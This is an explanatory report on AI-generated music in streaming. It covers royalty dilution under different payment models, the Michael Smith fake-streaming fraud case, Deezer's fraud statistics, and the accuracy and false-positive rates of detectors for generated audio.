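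The minimum might also encourage more fraud. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, modelled artists who can buy fake plays that the service fails to detect. A low minimum doesn't change the cheating artists' behaviour because they already have enough plays to qualify, but a slightly higher one leads them to buy just enough extra plays to reach it, which leaves every artist worse off, including them. However, Yu treats each track as a separate artist and leaves out the requirement that plays come from a minimum number of different listeners. That requirement raises the cost of cheating, though perhaps not by much for a large catalogue, because the same 50 fake accounts could play every track in a catalogue of 1,000.

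### How much other artists lose

Under pro-rata payment, anything a generated track earns reduces what other recordings earn. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that artists and their advocates had become concerned in recent months that a surge of AI music would cut musicians' pay. Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026) reports that Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal, complained in October that AI imitations had polluted the blues charts, and that he wanted streaming services to pay less for such music.

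Generated tracks draw 1–3% of Deezer's streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025 and didn't pay for them. If 85% are still fraudulent, the paid remainder is 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer also excludes fraudulent plays of other music from paid streams, and these were most of the 8% of all streams that it judged fraudulent in 2025. Generated music therefore makes up roughly 0.16–0.49% of paid streams.

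A musician who earns $1,000 a year from Deezer would lose between $1.60 and $4.90. The loss adds up across the industry, but it is small for each musician, and Deezer calls the effect on human artists' royalties "minimal". The top of that range is about the same share of royalties that Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum shifted from tracks below the threshold to tracks above it.

The estimate could be too low for two reasons. Deezer's fraud figure was "up to" 85%, so the average may be lower. If 70% were fraudulent, the paid remainder would double to 0.3–0.9% of all streams. Deezer can also count only the generated tracks that its detector recognises.

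The loss could be larger on services that detect less, because they pay for the fake plays they miss and may also recommend generated tracks, which gives those tracks more real plays. The table starts from the top of Deezer's range and varies both factors.

| Situation | Generated share of streams | Paid generated share of all streams | Approximate loss per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's figures | 3% | 0.45% | $4.50 |
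| Service catches half as many of the fake plays | 3% | 1.7% | $17 |
| Service catches none of them | 3% | 3% | $30 |
| Real plays rise tenfold, same fake plays caught | About 7% | 4.5% | $45 |

Spotify and Apple have not published enough to place them in this table. AI music makes up under 0.5% of usage on Apple, so the loss there would stay below $5 per $1,000 even if Apple paid for every play. Wendel reported that most people who joined Deezer from other services in October brought generated music with them. This is the best hint that exposure is greater elsewhere, though these users may seldom play it. Boisvert (2026) reported in *By Refusing to Pay Royalties to AI Music* that Tidal has stopped paying royalties on AI music, which brings the loss there close to zero if Tidal can recognise the tracks.

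This is consistent with Grainge's complaint about the blues, because an average across the whole service hides losses concentrated among similar artists. A generated track increases S in the formula, which lowers every artist's income by the same small percentage. It can also take plays directly from a similar artist, which lowers that artist's own s. If a popular blues playlist gave a fifth of its places to generated tracks, the human guitarists on it might lose about a fifth of the plays it brings them, while a jazz pianist would lose almost nothing.

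### The forecast for 2028

The most quoted forecast is far more pessimistic. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) equated that to a loss of €4 billion in 2028 and a total of €10 billion over five years.

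The forecast covers other income as well as streaming, so it isn't quite comparable with the Deezer estimate. If the loss came only from dilution on streaming services, generated tracks would have to take 24% of the pool, nearly fifty times the top of that estimate. Outside streaming, PMP Strategy expected generated music to reach around 60% of the revenues of music libraries, which license background music for uses such as films and advertisements. Replacement seems much more plausible there than among fans of a particular singer, because a producer who needs a short piece of background music may not mind who made it.

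The 24% loss is also relative to a world without generative AI, so creators' total income could still grow between now and 2028. CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* describes the loss as "potential cannibalisation", meaning that generated works replace human ones. CISAC represents songwriters and composers and wants governments to protect them, which gives it a reason to publicise a large number. Deezer took part in the study and quotes the result in the same press release where it calls the present effect minimal. Both can be true, but listening figures from late 2026 give little sign that streaming is heading for a loss of that size.

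### User-centric and artist-centric payment

Under user-centric payment, a service divides each subscriber's money among only the artists that subscriber played. Artist-centric payment keeps a common pool but gives some streams more weight than others.

Deezer and Universal announced in March 2023 that they would explore new payment models (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, 2023). Under the artist-centric scheme that followed, Deezer counts a stream double if the artist has at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. It doubles the weight again if the listener actively chose the song, for example by searching for it. The scheme also excludes noise tracks from the royalty pool.

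In a hypothetical example, two subscribers each pay $10, of which $5 reaches the recording pool. Anna looks up the singer and plays her songs 20 times in a month. Ben leaves on a playlist of generated piano music from a bulk uploader, which adds up to 180 plays. The singer has enough other listeners to qualify for Deezer's extra weight, but the bulk uploader doesn't.

| Payment method | Singer | Bulk uploader |
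|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| User-centric | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Artist-centric, singer's streams count double | $1.82 | $8.18 |
| Artist-centric, singer's streams count four times | $3.08 | $6.92 |

Under pro-rata payment, $4 of Anna's money goes to an uploader she has never heard. User-centric payment stops that, but it would also keep her money from Ben's favourite human band if he had played that band 180 times instead. Ghosh and colleagues compared payment methods using 27 billion plays by about 583,000 people. The artists who earned most per stream under the alternatives to pro-rata tended to have occasional listeners, while those who earned least had devoted fans who played a lot of music. Switching from pro-rata would therefore move money away from bands with obsessive followers as well as some background music.

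Economists disagree about whether user-centric payment is better than pro-rata. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero favour user-centric payment because it considers how many people listen to an artist as well as how much they listen. Yu cites one study in which both artists and the service can prefer pro-rata, and another in which pro-rata gives listeners a fairer result when artists can choose the quality of their music.

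There is less disagreement about fake plays. Under user-centric payment, a fake account costs $10 in this example and returns at most $5, so it always loses money. Under pro-rata payment, it returns $5 if it plays as much as the average subscriber, and becomes profitable at about twice that. At $0.004 a stream, the account needs 2,500 plays a month to earn back $10. Software that plays each track for 31 seconds could do that in less than 22 hours.

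Yu defends pro-rata by arguing that a service with good detection can keep fake accounts below the profitable level. Even when it can't, the total number of fake plays has a limit, because each one lowers the value of all the others. But that limit can be very high. With the prices above, if a fake account can play ten times as much as an average subscriber without detection, Yu's formula allows up to eight fake streams for every real one. Yu also suggests mixing the two methods. If a service paid out half the money by each method, a fake account would have to play three times as much as the average subscriber to make a profit, instead of twice as much.

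Ghosh and colleagues propose a different compromise. A subscriber who listens more directs more money to artists, as under pro-rata, but never more than the subscription fee, so a fake account can at best break even. The cap changes nothing in the example, because Ben's 180 plays direct only $9, less than his $10 fee. The method works well against fake accounts but does very little about generated music that a real person plays.

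User-centric payment could even make mass uploading more attractive when the plays are real. If Anna played only ten songs one month and one was a generated track, its uploader would receive 50 cents, enough to pay for a download from Suno. Under pro-rata payment, the same play would earn $0.004. An uploader with 1,000 tracks on a service has more chances to have one among those ten songs. Neither study examines this case directly. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately excluded AI-generated content, and Yu assumed a fixed set of artists.

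Artist-centric payment does more to discourage an uploader who spreads songs across many names than one who uses a single name. If 1,000 tracks get a total of 150,000 plays a year under 100 invented artists, each artist averages only 125 plays a month and none qualifies for the extra weight. Under a single name, the artist would average 12,500 plays a month and qualify if at least 500 people listened. In the example with Anna, if the uploader qualified too and she hadn't searched for the singer, the split would go back to $1 and $9.

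## Fake plays and the generated catalogues that carry them

Under pro-rata payment, a fake account that plays music all day can earn far more than its subscription costs, provided the streaming service counts the plays. But if a thousand such accounts play the same five songs by an unknown artist, someone is likely to investigate. Anyone running many fake accounts therefore needs a large catalogue to spread the plays across, and large catalogues used to be hard to get.

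*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment that the US Department of Justice announced on 4 September 2024, is the best public account of how one man got his generated catalogue. Prosecutors gave the example of a billion fake plays, which would raise suspicion on one song but be harder to detect across tens of thousands. They wrote that each song would then be played only "a couple of times", which is a large understatement. A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each, far more than most tracks get, though still few compared with a hit.

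Smith explained the problem to an associate in May 2019: "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

Mass uploaders who use bots to play their songs don't need anyone to like the music, while ordinary mass uploaders need at least a few songs to find listeners.

### How Michael Smith got his songs

Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, owned only a small catalogue. According to the indictment, he first ran fake plays on a music publicist's songs, then tried selling plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither brought in enough songs.

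In 2018, Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, whom the indictment doesn't name. Under a contract dated February 2019, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, which he would own outright. He would pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The company eventually gave him hundreds of thousands of songs, which he released under randomly generated artist names such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event".

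The usual checks before publication would have had little to catch, since nobody could mistake Calorie Event for a misspelt star.

By June 2019, Smith was reporting income of about $110,000 a month. A 15 per cent share of that is $16,500, or $1.65 a song if the company delivered the full 10,000. A Suno subscriber can now generate a song for 50 cents or less, and doesn't need a partner to supply songs in bulk for a share of the proceeds. Without such partners, later cases may be harder to prove, because much of the evidence quoted against Smith comes from his emails to the people he worked with.

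### The sums in the charges

In October 2017, before he had any AI songs, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the business. He had 1,040 fake accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays a day in total. At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night, which no human subscriber does.

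The table compares this forecast with later figures. The 2023 figure comes from WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), and the others come from Smith's emails, as quoted in the indictment.

| Date | Fake plays | Income |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 (forecast) | 661,440 a day | About $99,000 a month |
| June 2019 | 88 million in total so far | About $110,000 a month |
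| One month in 2023 | 80.9 million | – |
| February 2024 | Over 4 billion since 2019 | $12 million since 2019 |

The last row works out to 0.3 cents per play, well below Smith's estimate but within the usual range for streaming. At that rate, the 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023 would have earned about $243,000.

The costs were low compared with the royalties. An account playing 636 songs a day would earn about $57 a month at 0.3 cents a play, several times the price of a subscription. At times Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts, and prosecutors alleged that he spent more than $1.3 million of the royalties on them between about 2020 and 2023. That is roughly a ninth of the $12 million he claimed to have earned.

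### What the distributors noticed

Distributors and streaming services noticed Smith's plays early. In March 2018, a distributor in Manhattan warned him that one of his songs fitted the pattern of streaming abuse. He denied intending any abuse and asked the company to release the song anyway. In October, after reports from several services, the same distributor told him it planned to remove all his releases. He replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever" and asked how to appeal.

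Smith began running fake plays on the AI songs that month. In March 2019, a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud, and he denied that too. In March 2023, he promised a third distributor, in Florida, that he wouldn't engage in fraudulent streaming.

Nearly six years passed between the first warning and Smith's boast of $12 million in February 2024. Individual companies could evidently recognise suspicious plays, but a warning from one didn't keep him from working with others. The industry's later promises to share information about bad actors are meant to fix this weakness. The Smith case is a good argument for them, since his history gave distributors much stronger grounds for suspicion than the music itself did.

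The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that collects some songwriting royalties from streaming services in the United States, stopped paying Smith in the spring of 2023 and confronted him. His representatives insisted that he had written the songs himself and that none were computer-generated.

### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, alleging that he obtained more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026, he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud conspiracy, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the amount prosecutors said he obtained through the scheme, according to Curcio (2026), *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*. The forfeiture is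 therefore a safer figure for the fraud than the $10 million in the original charges or the $12 million in Smith's email.

On 6 October 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced a North Carolina man to 18 months in prison for streaming fraud (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes the case as the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States and one of the first anywhere, after an earlier prosecution in Denmark.

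Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison, partly because the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. The loss to each musician was indeed small. Even if the whole $12 million had come out of Spotify's recording royalties, at about $2.4 million a year, a musician earning $1,000 from Spotify would have lost around 30 cents annually. But a loss that small gives no single musician a reason to sue, which makes criminal prosecution more important as a deterrent. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance told the court that people commit this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk in it.

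### What Deezer's 85% measures

Smith's case shows that people can use generated music for fake plays on a large scale, but one case can't show how common this is. The most quoted figure is from Deezer (2026), which announced in January that up to 85% of the plays of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, "depending on the month", compared with 8% of plays across all music on the service.

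A play is fraudulent if no genuine listener chose to make it. The Manhattan distributor's terms, quoted in Smith's indictment, define manipulation as creating plays that don't represent "bona fide end-user listening". How the song was made doesn't matter, so a bot playing a singer's home recording creates a fraudulent play, but a person playing a Suno track because they like it does not.

Services generally identify fake plays from how accounts behave, such as how long they play without a break and whether many of them play the same obscure songs. Deezer's announcement doesn't give its criteria or an error rate. Its figure depends on one system that detects generated tracks and another that detects fake plays. The true share would be higher than reported if the second system misses fake plays, and lower if it flags unusual but honest listening.

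Press reports have changed the meaning of the 85% figure. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, applied it to tracks instead of plays. Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reported that Deezer had caught up to 85% of the fraudulent plays, which would make the figure a detection rate.

The 85% figure is the share of plays that are fake, and a small share of uploaders can produce it. Smith alone accounted for billions of plays. Suppose 100 people each release one generated track, and 90 of them get ten real plays each while the other ten buy 510 fake plays each. Of the 6,000 plays, 5,100 are fake, which is 85%, although only a tenth of the uploaders cheated.

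Deezer's refusal to recommend generated tracks also raises the fraudulent share of their plays. If recommendations increased real plays tenfold and bot plays stayed the same, that share would fall from 85% to about 36%.

Deezer nevertheless says it knows that people upload most AI music to commit fraud. That may be true, but the share of plays can't establish it. The number of generated tracks with substantial fake activity would be much stronger evidence, and the number of accounts behind them would be better still. Deezer may already be collecting similar data, because in July 2026 it announced that it would delete generated tracks used for fake plays, according to PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

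The comparison with all music is more reliable. If generated tracks drew 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, then roughly 6% to 7% of plays of other tracks were fake. A play of a generated track was therefore at least ten times as likely to be fraudulent. This somewhat overstates the difference, because 85% is the figure for the worst month, while the 8% for all music covers the whole year.

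In September 2025, generated tracks drew about 0.5% of plays, and Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) put the fraudulent share of those plays at up to 70%. On those figures, real plays of generated music were about 0.15% of all plays, the same as the low end of the estimate from Deezer's later numbers. If the low end is right, all of the growth in generated music's share of plays came from fake plays. Wendel was still giving the 2025 fraud figure in October 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the fraudulent share has changed this year.

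### How common fake plays are overall

Most fake plays on Deezer are of music that isn't AI-generated. In 2025, 8% of all plays on the service were fake, and generated tracks accounted for at most about a third of those (2.6 percentage points), and perhaps as little as a tenth.

In an earlier study, the Centre national de la musique, a French public body that supports the music industry, estimated that 1% to 3% of streams in France in 2021 were fraudulent. Deezer's figure of 8% is well above that. It would still be more than 5% without any generated music, so generated music can't account for the whole difference.

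Some of the difference probably comes from how the two figures were made. The French study covered one country, while Deezer operates in more than 180. Detection may also have improved in four years, which would raise the measured rate even if cheating stayed the same. The study relied on what Deezer, Spotify and Qobuz had detected themselves, so its figure was a minimum and not a fully independent check on the services. An outside researcher would need access to listening records to produce a better estimate.

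### Uncounted plays, withheld money and fines

The mildest response is to leave fake plays out of the royalty calculation, as Deezer does, so that the uploader earns nothing from them and they don't reduce other artists' royalties. If the service discovers the fraud after reporting the plays, it can withhold the money or ask the distributor to return it. A service or distributor may also remove the track, or everything the uploader has released. When the fake plays seem to come from a distributor's whole operation, a service can suspend deliveries from that distributor, as Spotify briefly did with Boomy.

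In 2024, Spotify began fining labels and distributors about €10 per track for each month in which it judges at least 90% of the track's plays to be artificial. A large catalogue makes fake plays harder to notice but increases the potential fine, which could reach about €10,000 a month for 1,000 tracks if Spotify caught all of them.

Spotify fines the distributor, which has good reason to pass the fine on to its customer. Three months of fines on a single track come to €30, more than a DistroKid customer on the cheapest plan pays in a year. Distributors can deduct the fine from the customer's royalties, but they are more likely to recover it from an honest musician who still uses the account than from a bulk uploader who has abandoned one and may have left no royalties to deduct.

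### Musicians penalised for plays they didn't buy

A service can leave a play uncounted if it knows only that the play is fake, but fining a musician fairly requires knowing who bought the play, which listening records don't normally show. A musician may have hired a promoter without realising that the promoter used bots. The owner of a playlist may have bought plays for the whole list, including songs by people who had never heard of it. A rival or a prankster could also have bought the plays.

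Spotify's 90% threshold protects well-known artists more than beginners. If the singer's home recording gets 100 real plays in a month, 900 fake ones are enough to reach the threshold. A song with 100,000 real plays would need 900,000 fake ones. Her 100 monthly plays earn about 40 cents, so one fine would wipe out roughly two years of royalties from that song.

Devi McCallion, whose trouble collecting royalties The Fader reported in 2024, is one musician caught up in doubtful claims of this kind. It is hard to say how many others there are, because services don't publish how often they reverse a decision, and a musician who denies buying plays may be lying.

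In his letters, Smith told one service that it had offered no proof, given him no chance to defend himself and withheld his money. He said he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. An innocent musician could have written all of this, so a denial alone does very little to help whoever reads the appeal judge whether it is honest.

Musicians usually appeal to their distributor first, because they have no contract with the streaming service. But the distributor often has only the report sent by the service, which keeps the listening records. Smith contacted his distributor and then the service, and still complained that nobody would show him the evidence. According to his representative, who asked the MLC for proof, staff refused and suggested asking Smith.

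The companies were right about Smith, and they have a sound reason to keep their detection methods private, since a full explanation would help others cheat. But a service could tell a musician which month, country or playlist the flagged plays came from without revealing how it detected them. A musician who had hired a promoter could then check what the promoter had done, and one whose music had been added to a suspicious playlist could ask for it to be taken off.

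Distributors could also use evidence they already have. Fake plays on one of a singer's ten songs, after years of ordinary listening, are quite weak evidence against her. Similar plays on all 1,000 songs in a new account are much stronger evidence, because few people other than the account's owner would have a reason to pay for them. In the first case the distributor could accept that the plays won't count and pass on a fine only if they recur. That would sometimes let a small cheat off, but the 900 fake plays in the example would have earned only $3.60 even if Spotify had paid for them.

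## How generated tracks are detected, and how often detectors err

Streaming services find fake plays in their listening records, but software that detects generated tracks can analyze only the audio. Deezer's upload counts depend on such software, as does enforcement, usually, of bans like CD Baby's and Tidal's. Published detectors are more than 99% accurate on music similar to their training data but much less accurate on other music. Even a very low error rate affects many musicians when a service receives nearly 100,000 human-made tracks a day.

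### From audio to a score

A typical detector works in four steps:

1. Software measures the strength of each frequency at each moment, as in audio fingerprinting, and produces a grid called a spectrogram.
2. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples of generated and human-made music, compares the grid with the patterns it has learned.
3. The classifier gives the track a score between 0 and 1, often by averaging the scores of many short clips.
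4. The detector flags the track if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

The company running the detector chooses the score at which a track is flagged as generated. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer musicians but misses more generated tracks. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that AI made 90% of the song, and it may not mean a 90% chance that the song is generated either.

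If a classifier's human-made training examples were mostly classical and its generated ones mostly rap, it could score well just by recognising classical music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), three Deezer researchers, avoided this in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* by using the same songs for both sets. Many song generators first produce a compressed description of a song, which a component called a decoder then turns into sound. The researchers took 25,000 human-made tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, then compressed and rebuilt each one in nine ways. This produced 225,000 artificial versions with the same melodies, singers and genres as the originals.

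One detector classified 99.8% of the test clips correctly, though each lasted less than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 clips from MusicGen, a text-to-music generator whose output it had not been trained on.

Every artificial track in the training set was a human performance that had been run through a decoder, so the detector learned to recognise signs of that kind of processing. Those signs are good evidence that a generator made a track, but they don't directly show who wrote or performed it.

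### The peaks that decoders leave

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), a follow-up from the same team, explains where one of these traces comes from. A decoder may start with only a few hundred values per second and must produce the 44,100 or 48,000 in a normal audio file. It does this in stages called upsampling layers. In a common design, each layer inserts zeros between the values it receives, then smooths the result with a short filter.

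Inserting zeros copies the signal's frequency spectrum to higher frequencies at regular intervals. The spectrum usually has a strong peak at 0 hertz, which represents the signal's average value, so each copy adds another peak.

Suppose a layer receives 1,000 values per second and turns them into 8,000. A digital signal can carry frequencies up to half its number of values per second, in this case 4,000 hertz, so the copied peaks appear at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. The next layer copies all of these peaks. Encodec, a widely used decoder, has four such layers, which multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. To produce 48,000 values per second it must start with 150, so the theory predicts 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000.

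The smoothing filters are too short to remove all the peaks. Music normally hides the peaks, but they stay at the same frequencies while the notes change. Because of this, the researchers could average the spectrum over a whole track, which blurred the notes into a smooth slope, and then subtract the slope to leave the peaks.

To test whether the peaks depend on the training music, researchers trained one decoder design four times: once on each of three music collections, and once more on one of those collections from a different random starting point. The peaks appeared in the same places every time. A generator company therefore can't remove them by training on more or better music, though it could change its decoder's design.

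*MUSEBENCH* (2026) found the same kind of trace, which was easier to see after taking the spectrum of the spectrum, a calculation that picks out regular spacing. It also lists clues unrelated to upsampling, such as sung nonsense syllables and passages that no player could physically perform. These clues might remain if the decoder changed, but they seem riskier grounds for an accusation, because a human singer can sing nonsense and a producer can program an unplayable drum part.

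### Unfamiliar generators and altered audio

The detector in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* has only about 10,000 parameters, compared with 20 million in the rival detector SpecTTTra. It recognised every test track from Suno v3.5 and from the version of Udio in its training data, and correctly passed 99.97% of human-made tracks. It caught only 39.83% of tracks from another version of Udio. The researchers suspected that Udio had changed its decoder between versions. SpecTTTra caught 96% of tracks from that version, so it was probably using other clues as well.

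Afchar and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their earlier detector. When they trained it on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually caught almost nothing. It seemed to detect only traces like those in its training data and to classify everything else as human-made. They compared maintaining a detector to maintaining antivirus software, which needs regular updates. "We cannot magically generalize to everything," Afchar told Scienceline for *AI music is more common and harder to catch than ever* (2025). The article also reported that the French company IRCAM Amplify had updated its commercial detector for a new version of Suno.

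Han, Wang and Gui (2026), in *MusicDET*, tried to avoid the problem by training only on human-made music and flagging whatever seemed unlikely to belong with it. Their method did better than conventional detectors on unfamiliar generators, but it may also flag human music that is unlike anything in the training collection.

Ordinary audio processing can also hide or move the traces. After Afchar and colleagues slightly changed the pitch of their test clips, the detector caught only 1% to 3% of those rebuilt with the two most modern decoders. Its overall accuracy was still 66.6% because it still recognised nearly all the human-made clips and those from older decoders, so an overall figure can conceal almost complete failure on the generators that matter most. Low-quality re-encoding and added noise also caused large drops in accuracy. Retraining on altered clips restored most of the accuracy,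 but only for the alterations included in the training.

Other detectors have the same problem as Deezer's software. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that every detector tested in *The AI music arms race* (2025), including a commercial one, failed after simple changes to the audio. The 2025 study covered 30,000 full tracks, 20,000 of them generated.

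Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector that handles changes of speed. Speeding up a recording multiplies all its frequencies by the same number, so the pattern of peaks moves sideways on a logarithmic scale but keeps its shape. The detector slides a stored pattern along the scale to find the best fit, which also shows how much the speed changed. The researchers used 5,000 tracks from Suno v5 and 5,000 human-made ones. Judging by their scores, the detector caught about 98% of speed-altered Suno tracks. It caught only about 16% of pitch-shifted ones at the standard threshold, but it still tended to score them higher than human-made music, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

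This resistance to speed changes seems to come with more false accusations. If the test set was half human-made, like the full dataset, the version trained on unaltered music wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unaltered human-made tracks, compared with about 0.5% for the version trained on altered music. A service that wants to catch uploaders who disguise their AI tracks may therefore have to wrongly flag more people who don't use AI.

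Generated music is harder still to detect in broadcast audio, because presenters talk over short pieces of music. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on 3,294 one-minute excerpts that imitated television sound, and found that they failed. A later paper, *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026), used 40 hours of real television. Even a detector trained for broadcast gave many generated and human-made pieces similar scores, so no threshold can separate them. Detection is easier for streaming services because they receive the complete track without a presenter talking over it.

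Most of these failures let generated music through rather than wrongly flagging human-made music. The detector passed at least 99.3% of human-made clips under every alteration that Afchar and colleagues tried. A detector that is easy to fool can therefore still be fairly safe for musicians, at least if they make the kind of music it was tested on.

### What a small error rate does at scale

In April 2026, Deezer received about 95,000 tracks a day that were not fully AI-generated. If all of them were human-made, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 950 a day, or nearly 350,000 a year. At a rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about ten a day, or about 3,500 a year.

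The next table applies published error rates to the same 95,000 tracks. The speed-resistant detector's rate is the estimate above, and the other rates come from the researchers' results or from Deezer.

| Detector and test | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer's first published detector, very short clips | 0.3% | 285 |
| Spectral-peak detector, open-source decoders | 0.13% | 124 |
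| Spectral-peak detector, Suno and Udio | 0.03% | 29 |
| Speed-resistant detector, unaltered music | About 0.5% | About 475 |
| Deezer's commercial detector, as stated | Under 0.01% | Under 10 |

Deezer (2026) advertises 99.8% accuracy, which it explains as missing two in every 1,000 generated tracks. At 75,000 generated tracks a day, that is about 150 missed. The 99.8% figure does not cover false positives, for which Schmahl gives a separate Deezer figure of fewer than one in 10,000 genuine recordings. Applying the 0.2% error rate to human-made music would give 190 wrongly flagged tracks a day, about twenty times too many if that separate figure is right.

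Confirming a rate that low takes a large test. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the spectral-peak detector in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* and got no false positives on their test set, which would have held about 7,500 human-made tracks. By the usual statistical rule, that shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.04%, or 38 tracks a day. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human-made tracks with no false positives. Deezer has more than enough music for such a test but hasn't published one.

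The number of musicians wrongly flagged depends on how much human-made music arrives, which has stayed fairly steady at Deezer. The share of generated music affects something else, namely how likely it is that a flagged track really is generated. If a share g of all tracks is generated, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are wrong is:

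(1 − g) × f / ((1 − g) × f + g × d)

The table uses Deezer's stated detection rate of 99.8% for d.

| Generated share of tracks | Wrong flags, 1% false-positive rate | Wrong flags, 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% (Deezer, January 2025) | 8% | 0.09% |
| 44% (Deezer, April 2026) | 1.3% | 0.013% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate is wrong about once in every 80 tracks it flags from Deezer's daily intake. At a small label where only 1% of submissions are generated, about half of its flags are wrong. On a catalogue recorded before song generators existed, every flag is wrong. A detector that works well for Deezer can therefore be a poor basis for accusing someone whose label or distributor attracts few AI uploaders.

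A company could measure how often its detector wrongly flags human music by running it on recordings from before 2020 and publishing the number of flags, without having to ask anyone how they made a song. The result might slightly understate the error rate for newer human recordings, which involve more digital processing.

SubmitHub's figures are much harder to interpret. Its detector flagged 38.5% of its July 2026 sample as at least partly generated, and 31% of flagged artists denied using AI. If that share is typical and the denials are all true, the detector wrongly flags about 16% of human-made music. That rate is so far above those in the published tests that some of the denials are probably false, but if even a small fraction are true, SubmitHub's error rate is well above Deezer's.

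Detection errors also affect some genres more than others. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, relays reports of false positives from SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud. Boisvert says electronic music is affected most, including synthesizer tracks from the 1980s, along with darkwave and post-punk. Boisvert calls the effect on independent music "catastrophic" but doesn't say how many tracks were involved. The 1980s tracks are certain errors because they predate AI music generators. If a detector reacts to a producer's favourite synthesizer, it may flag many of that producer's songs, and running the same detector again won't provide independent evidence.

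Dugelay and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as one piece of evidence for a human reviewer, not as sufficient reason to act automatically. At Deezer's stated error rate, fewer than ten flags a day would be wrong, but a reviewer would have to find them among 75,000 correct ones. It would be more realistic to review only the flags that musicians dispute.

### Partly generated music

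When a singer records her own voice over a generated backing, labelling the song either "human" or "AI" is inaccurate. Rigaud and colleagues tested how a detector responds to such songs. They took 150 songs with separate vocal and accompaniment tracks (stems), ran one stem, both or neither through Encodec, and mixed the results at five balances, producing 3,000 mixtures.

With the vocals and backing at their original relative volumes, the detector labelled 98.7% of songs with real vocals and an artificial backing as fully generated. It gave the same label to 55.3% of songs with artificial vocals and a real backing, and to only 12% of them when the vocals were much quieter. The detector looks for peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz, where drums are usually stronger than voices, so it detects a generated backing more easily than generated vocals.

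If commercial detectors behave the same way, Deezer's count of fully generated tracks includes some on which a real person sings. If Tidal relied on a similar detector, its ban would also wrongly catch such tracks, and a song with a cloned voice over a real band would have a fair chance of passing.

Separating the vocals from the backing and testing each one worked badly. The separation software left traces of the artificial backing in the vocal track, and the detector labelled real vocals as generated 94.7% of the time. The researchers then left the song mixed and compared the detector's score, moment by moment, with how loud each part was. If the score falls to nothing whenever the backing plays alone, for instance, the voice is more likely to be the generated part. This cut the error to 26.2%, which is still far too high for deciding whose song to reject. The researchers tested only two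 stems, and a commercial song may have dozens.

Testing short segments, as Modulate's detector does, can reveal that only part of a song was generated, such as the bridge, which an average over the whole track might hide. But shorter segments contain less evidence. In tests by Rigaud and colleagues, the false-positive rate was 0.025% for ten-second segments, 0.5% for two-second segments and 2% for one-second segments. A three-minute song contains 90 two-second segments, so if errors were independent, a human-made song would have more than a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong flag. Segment results are useful for showing a reviewer where to listen, but a single flagged segment is weak evidence that a song contains generated music.

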